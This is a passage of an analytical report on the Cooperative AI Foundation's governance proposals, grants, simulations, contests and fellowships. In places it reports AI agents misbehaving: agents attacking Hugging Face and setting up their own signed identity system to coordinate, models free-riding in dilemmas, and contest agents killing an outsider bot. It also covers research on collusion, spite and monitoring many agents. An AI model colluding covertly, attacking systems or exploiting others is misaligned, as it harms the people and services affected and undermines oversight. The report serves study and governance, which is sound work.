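A week later, CAIF published a governance memo based on a workshop that it had held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, at a conference in Paris. According to CAIF's *New Memo* (2026), it proposes five kinds of action:

- Identify: create standard IDs for agents and registries of models, so that people can trace who is responsible for what an agent does.
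- Evaluate: test how agents behave when they meet other systems, including whether they fight, collude or give in to hostile influence.
- Monitor: watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed at which agents act.
- Report: set up channels for reporting incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: use liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

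Much of this was already CAIF's position, and the main additions are insurance and purchasing standards. In CAIF's *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024), policy manager Marta Bieńkiewicz called for agent IDs, tests with several agents and clear liability. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, compared agents to ships, which broadcast their position and can be traced to an owner. In CAIF's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025), Norman and Hammond argued for monitoring groups of agents as well as individual models.

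Of the memo's proposals, evaluation has advanced the most, though most of that work came before the memo. Anderson found multi-agent tests in only a few system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. Government AI safety institutes had begun to develop evaluation methods by August 2025, according to Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz. There has also been some reporting. OpenAI published its own account of the Hugging Face incident and let outsiders investigate, but it did so voluntarily and chose which dates they could examine. The other three actions seem to still be under discussion. At a seminar on 10 September, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), CAIF was still asking which organisations should carry out the memo's proposals.

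The July incident strengthens the case for monitoring. Axios reports that OpenAI did not know its test was connected to the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. The incident also complicates the case for IDs, because a reliable identity makes an agent easier to hold to account but also helps agents trust each other when they are not supposed to be working together. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacking Hugging Face invented their own ID system after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 published cryptographic keys, and they sent 429 signed messages.

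The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to official adoption of CAIF's ideas. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz welcomed it as the first governance framework to acknowledge risks from interactions between agents, but did not say that CAIF had influenced the text. They expected the European standards bodies to replace the code with formal standards by 2027. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the committee responsible, spoke at CAIF's September seminar. CAIF therefore has access to the people who write the rules, but that doesn't mean it influences what they write.

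### Helping people cooperate

Norman and Hammond say cooperative AI has two strands: preventing harm from interactions between agents, and building tools that help people cooperate. Much more of the blog is about preventing harm. Only two of the 15 seminars that CAIF lists from June 2025 to November 2026 are mainly about democracy.

The fullest essay on helping people is Low and Duys's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (2026). During a fellowship run by AI Safety South Africa, they built Habermolt, a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. *HABERMOLT* (2026), a paper they wrote with Hammond and others, starts from the fact that deliberation takes more time and attention than most people can give. On Habermolt, an agent interviews its user, records the user's views and joins the debates where it is confident it can represent those views. The agents propose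 statements the group might agree on, then rank them to choose a winner. Users can return at any time to correct what their agent has said, and the site recalculates the result.

Low and Duys acknowledge several weaknesses. An agent can shape an opinion by its choice of questions. In a debate on banning social media for children under 15, a parent may lean towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks about the power of the state. The ranking favours bland statements that nobody objects to, and one person could send several agents to sway the result. Low and Duys came to think that correction by users mattered most, but it was hard to get people to come back, even with emails about the positions they were most likely to dispute. If users don't return, their agents may end up reflecting the habits of the underlying model. The essay gives no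 figures on how many users returned, so it is better evidence that such a site can run than that it represents people well.

Others in the field are also doubtful. CAIF's blog post *'Supercooperation'* (2026) reports on a workshop on AI and democracy where 57 participants voted on 33 statements. The most widely accepted statement was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail once they face real political incentives.

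The posts rarely discuss war or diplomacy, and none of the 29 titles mentions either, although the founding texts discussed pandemics and agreements between states, and CAIF's main funder wants to reduce the risk of catastrophic conflict. One exception is *Cooperative AI and Governance*, which suggests that an AI mediator could hold each side's secret compromise offers and erase them if no deal was possible. The policy posts also say little about the drawbacks of their proposals. For instance, an ID that lets a regulator trace an agent could also reveal what the person behind it has been doing.

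## What have its grants, contests and training programmes produced?

Most of CAIF's money goes to university researchers. By December 2024 it had made 12 awards, worth $2,722,119, £176,370 and €172,000, or a little over $3 million altogether. CAIF's list of grants gives these details:

| Researchers | University | Amount | Years | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | 2021–25 | Game theory for AI agents |
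| Foerster, Schroeder de Witt | Oxford | £166,370 | 2021–23 | Agents that learn alongside other learners |
| Hadfield-Menell | MIT | $134,175 | 2023–24 | Melting Pot contest |
| Khan | University College London | £10,000 | 2023 | Opponent shaping |
| Halpern | Cornell | $123,682 | 2023–25 | Understanding and signalling intentions |
| Barfuss | Bonn | €172,000 | 2023–25 | Spontaneous cooperation in large groups |
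| Jaques, Levine | Washington, Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–25 | Cooperation and negotiation in language models |
| Gerstgrasser, Parkes | Harvard | $140,000 | 2024 | Leaders that commit to a strategy |
| Procaccia | Harvard | $233,264 | 2024–25 | Aligning AI with a group of people |
| Gerstenberg, Sadigh | Stanford | $500,000 | 2024–25 | How people judge helping and hindering |
| Chakraborty, Wellman | Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–26 | Measuring cooperation |
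| Kleiman-Weiner | Washington | $293,574 | 2024–26 | Norms for sharing resources |

CAIF published an updated list in April 2026, so these totals understate what it has given since.

The first award set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. The lab aims to work out the decision theory and game theory that machines would need to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation. It also runs workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme. The title of a talk by Conitzer, *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, sums up one of the ideas behind the lab. Economists have to take people's preferences and beliefs as given, but engineers can choose those of a machine. The talk opens with a warning about machines that bargain badly, in which one self-driving car asks another whether its passenger would take the wheel and pull over if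 tailgated, and the second car's evasive reply reveals the answer.

Tewolde and Caspar Oesterheld, both researchers at Carnegie Mellon, wrote posts for CAIF's blog in summer 2026, though that does not mean the grant paid for their work. A lab's output is hard to credit to one funder. The results of the projects on shared resources and opponent shaping are easier to trace to their grants.

### Sharing a lake

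Max Kleiman-Weiner's grant supports work on GovSim, the simulation that produced the result on shared resources in CAIF's 2025 report. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish a shared lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch. The simulation then reveals every catch, the agents talk, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. A run succeeds if the stock lasts 12 months.

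The agents can therefore take half the stock each month without shrinking it, which is 10 tons each when the lake is full. If each takes 12 tons, 40 are left and the stock recovers only to 80. If they each take 12 again the next month, 20 are left, which grow to 40, and in the third month there are too few fish for each agent to take 12 tons.

Most models never achieved a successful run. GPT-4o did best, but its success rate fell from 53% to 33% when a greedy newcomer joined four agents that had already had three months to settle on a way of sharing. Overuse was 21% lower when the agents could talk.

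As Tilli's essay notes, asking what would happen if everybody did the same also helped. Piatti and colleagues describe this as a form of moral reasoning. But the prompt, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also gives the agents the sustainable limit, by telling them that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than that amount. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the agents not having to calculate the limit themselves.

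The grant may not have paid for these results, because the paper first appeared in April 2024 and the grant began that year. A better sign of the project's value is that other researchers have reused the simulation. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under them. Each agent also needed seven units of fish a round to avoid starving. Rehm tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

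When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. This result is encouraging but tentative, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, laws barely helped, and only one run in 40 succeeded. The agents often proposed expelling a member, which would have saved the rest, but then voted the proposal down.

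Rehm then replayed one expulsion law with small changes. It passed 8% of the time when the voters' preview named the agent who would be expelled, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no one being expelled. A shared reserve of 100 units made expulsion mostly unnecessary. With the reserve, 11 of 40 runs succeeded, ten of them with all five agents still present. These results support Tilli's warning that small changes in presentation can alter how cooperative a model appears.

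GovSim's early results suggested that more capable models would cooperate better, because weaker ones failed to foresee the effects of taking too much. But Tewolde later found that models almost always defected in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned at length first. The difference may be that GovSim gives even a selfish agent a reason to hold back, since it benefits from having fish left next month. However, Tewolde also cites a 2025 study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in which reasoning models free-rode on others even in repeated games, so foresight probably doesn't fully explain cooperation.

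### Teaching an opponent to cooperate

Two of the early grants supported work on opponent shaping. An ordinary learning agent treats other agents as part of its surroundings. It adjusts its actions according to the rewards they bring, without taking into account that the others are adjusting to it. In the game used earlier to explain conflict and collusion, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, two such learners tend to end up defecting.

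A shaper plays a series of games against a learner of this kind. After each game, the learner adjusts its strategy towards whatever gave it the most reward. The shaper is trained to maximise its own total reward over the series, so it can learn to accept a loss now if that shifts the learner's next adjustment in a way that helps the shaper later.

Suppose the shaper starts by cooperating and then copies the learner's last move. Over ten rounds, a learner that always defects gets 14 (5 once and 1 nine times), while one that always cooperates gets 30. So the learner gradually cooperates more, and both sides gain.

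Jakob Foerster, who leads the Oxford lab, published an early version of the idea with colleagues in 2018. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), Khan, Willi and colleagues presented Shaper, the first method to work in long games where a single decision can take many steps to carry out. They also found a basic flaw in the Coin Game, a test used in much of the earlier research. *Leading the Pack* (2023) covers games with more than two players. Khan's paper acknowledges CAIF's support alongside public funding and donated computing, so the small £10,000 grant contributed to a clear technical advance.

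It is less clear whether the advance favours cooperation. With the same payoffs, a shaper could cooperate in only three of every five rounds as long as the learner always cooperates, and defect permanently if it doesn't. The learner then averages 1.8 by always cooperating and about 1 otherwise, so it learns to cooperate, and the shaper averages 3.8. CAIF's description of the project mentions only the use of shaping to guide opponents towards better outcomes. Under CAIF's own test of differential progress, the project also needed some reason to expect that shaping would be used more for that purpose than to exploit learners.

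The method also needs an opponent that keeps learning. Today's language-model agents do most of their learning before they interact with other agents, so a shaper has less opportunity to influence what they learn.

### The 2025 round and the $10 million call

Some of the newer grants address the harmful side of these abilities. In July 2025, CAIF described five awards and mentioned four more that it had not yet published. Sophia Hatz, of Uppsala University's peace research department, received 639,830 Swedish kronor to find ways to measure how well AI systems can coerce others. Hers was the first award in a track for early-career researchers.

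Mia Taylor, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, received £74,344 to study how models acquire goals concerning other agents, such as spite. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. The grant was for research into whether models with more spiteful behaviour in their training data are more likely to become spiteful during later training by trial and error.

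The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) received 373,000 kronor to study how interactions between AI agents could affect international security and to raise the subject with diplomats. The remaining two awards went to Eugene Vinitsky at New York University ($150,974), for agents that adapt quickly to new partners in a version of the board game Diplomacy, and Finale Doshi-Velez at Harvard ($213,707), for AI that helps negotiators in humanitarian crises. War and diplomacy are therefore prominent in the grants, although the blog rarely covers them.

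Several recipients have other ties to CAIF. Conitzer, Foerster and Natasha Jaques are CAIF advisers, and Akbir Khan is an affiliate. Their projects received more than a third of the money awarded up to December 2024, though some of the four may have taken these roles after winning their grants. Several grantees also contributed to the 2025 report. Jesse Clifton, the trustee who co-wrote the essay on spite, had been lead researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

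CAIF's *Research Grants 2025* allows advisers, affiliates and contractors to apply, and CAIF promises that external reviewers will "play an important role" in judging their applications. Some overlap between CAIF and its applicants is hard to avoid in a small field, and a ban would exclude many of the best-qualified people. But the promise is vague, because it does not commit CAIF to following the reviewers' advice. CAIF also does not tell applicants who the reviewers are.

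The joint call of June 2026 is much larger than anything CAIF had funded before. It offers up to $10 million in two tiers: up to $300,000 for exploratory work, and $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious projects, each lasting one or two years. As CAIF's announcement explains, it covers four areas:

- Testbeds: realistic simulated markets and workplaces where researchers can study many agents together.
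- Agent networks: how groups of agents gain new abilities, become unstable or fail.
- Infrastructure: whether systems for identity, reputation and commitment hold up under attack.
- Oversight: ways to monitor large numbers of agents in use and limit the harm they do together.

CAIF's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the full text of the call, asks applicants to show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem, which is another form of CAIF's neglectedness test. Companies may join a project but not lead one. Schmidt Sciences manages the process, and the partner that funds a project may add its own conditions. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) presents the call as a way to build a global network of independent researchers. Their independence will depend partly on the funders' conditions, since Google DeepMind makes the kind of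 systems they will study.

The partners expected to announce the winners in autumn 2026. CAIF had not named any on its blog by 26 October, and on 5 December the top post on its home page was still from September.

### Two contests in cooperating with strangers

CAIF has sponsored two contests with Google DeepMind at the NeurIPS conference, each with $10,000 in prizes. They tested whether agents could cooperate with partners they had never met. This matters because an agent that cooperates only with copies of itself will be of little use among agents from other companies.

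The 2023 Melting Pot contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams. Teams designed groups of agents for four simple video-game worlds. In one, called Clean Up, everybody benefits if somebody does the cleaning, but each player would rather collect rewards. The organisers then tested each group in 51 situations the teams had not seen, placing it among unfamiliar bots, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as the minority. A team's score was the average reward of its own agents, on a scale where 1 matched the best existing method.

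*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight of the 23 finalists scored above 1, but high scores often had little to do with cooperation. The winning entry did no learning, because its designers had written separate rules for each world, including a way to tell teammates from strangers. In many high-scoring entries, the agents did well while the bots around them did badly. One video shows two agents from the same team killing the only outsider and then sharing the territory.

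The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". Their score measured only the first half of this definition, because it ignored what happened to the bots. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that future contests also count the effects on outsiders. They had assumed that entrants would use learning agents, which would not exploit this gap in the scoring.

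Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later estimated how good individual entries were at seven social skills in *Beyond the high score*, by comparing each entry's results in situations that needed a given skill with its results in situations that didn't. The higher-scoring entries stood out most in situations that needed none of the seven skills, and some lower-scoring entries were better at following conventions and returning favours. The estimates are rough because few situations tested some of the skills and the statistical model predicted some entries' scores too poorly to use. Even so, they support the organisers' view that the ranking did not reliably reward cooperation.

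The 2024 Concordia contest used text-based worlds instead of video games. It attracted 197 participants and 878 submissions, and 25 teams entered agents for evaluation. CAIF's *Cooperative AI Contest* compares the contest's worlds to tabletop role-playing games, with a language model as the game master. Agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, played games on a reality show, and negotiated an alliance between two villages under threat from raiders. Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2, and could change only the code around it, so that richer teams could not win by buying a better model.

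The organisers ranked the agents with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and the leading entries then played one another to decide the winner. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents clearly beat the baseline, a simple "rational" agent. Scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in situations that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

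These results are better evidence about small models in 2024 than about language models in general. Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce a meaningful answer. Several teams also reported much higher scores in the practice situations than in the 14 new ones used for the final evaluation, so they may have tuned their agents too closely to the practice set.

Contests that rank entrants against one another can also reward spite. In CAIF's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026), Oesterheld gives the example of a player who can secretly make an opponent lose 100 points without losing any themselves. A player who cares only about their own points has no reason to do this, but one who cares about rank would even give up a few points to do it, because the opponent might then fall below them in the table.

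Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each entrant plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it gains nothing from an opponent's loss. This gives less information about each entry, because in a field of 40 everyone would face about 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders could also merge the two tables and restore the incentive to lower opponents' scores, unless the organisers withheld some of the scores.

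The remedy would have done little for Melting Pot, where entrants played the organisers' bots, not each other. It suits the final round of Concordia better, because the leading agents played one another for the title. But with only five or six finalists, splitting them into two groups would leave each agent two or three opponents, too few for a reliable ranking. Oesterheld suspects that spite matters little in simple games and more in complex ones. Neither contest's results include a measure of spite.

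### Training new researchers

Since the first workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS in 2020, CAIF has added seminars, retreats, an online course and a summer school. The summer school ran for the second time in 2024, and again in 2025 and 2026. CAIF has also worked with the outside training programmes PIBBSS and MATS to support people early in their careers.

A full-time research fellowship in Cape Town ran for three months between January and April 2026, according to Granted, a directory of funding opportunities. CAIF describes it on its blog as Africa's first cooperative AI fellowship. Low and Duys probably built Habermolt, their website for debates between AI representatives, during this fellowship. If so, the programme produced a working website and a paper within months.

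The PhD fellowship is more competitive. CAIF chose 16 fellows from 150 applications for 2025 and 14 from 240 for 2026. CAIF reports a 35% rise in applications in *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, but an increase from 150 to 240 is 60%. A 35% rise to 240 would mean about 178 applications for 2025, so either CAIF counted the two years differently or one of the figures is wrong.

Fellows receive money for conferences and computing, and a few top applicants also get up to $40,000 a year for living expenses. One of the 2026 fellows will look inside models for the mechanisms that let agents coordinate secretly. Another will build decoy agents that try to draw others into collusion. At least three of the 14 fellows have supervisors who also hold CAIF grants, which makes it easier to build on earlier work but also concentrates support among a small group of people.

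Tilli (2025) acknowledges in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that such numbers prove little. The impact report covers CAIF's work up to the end of 2024 and consists mainly of activities and reasons to expect them to help, because research and training take years to have an effect. Two surveys come closest to showing one. After the 2024 summer school, 74% of attendees said they were more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI, and most participants in a retreat for senior researchers said it had led to new collaborations.

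People who have just enjoyed a free or subsidised event tend to speak well of it, and their motivation may fade. The fellowship allows a better test, because CAIF knows which applicants it turned down. If fellows went on to do more work on cooperative AI than applicants who narrowly missed out, that would be good evidence that the programme changes careers.
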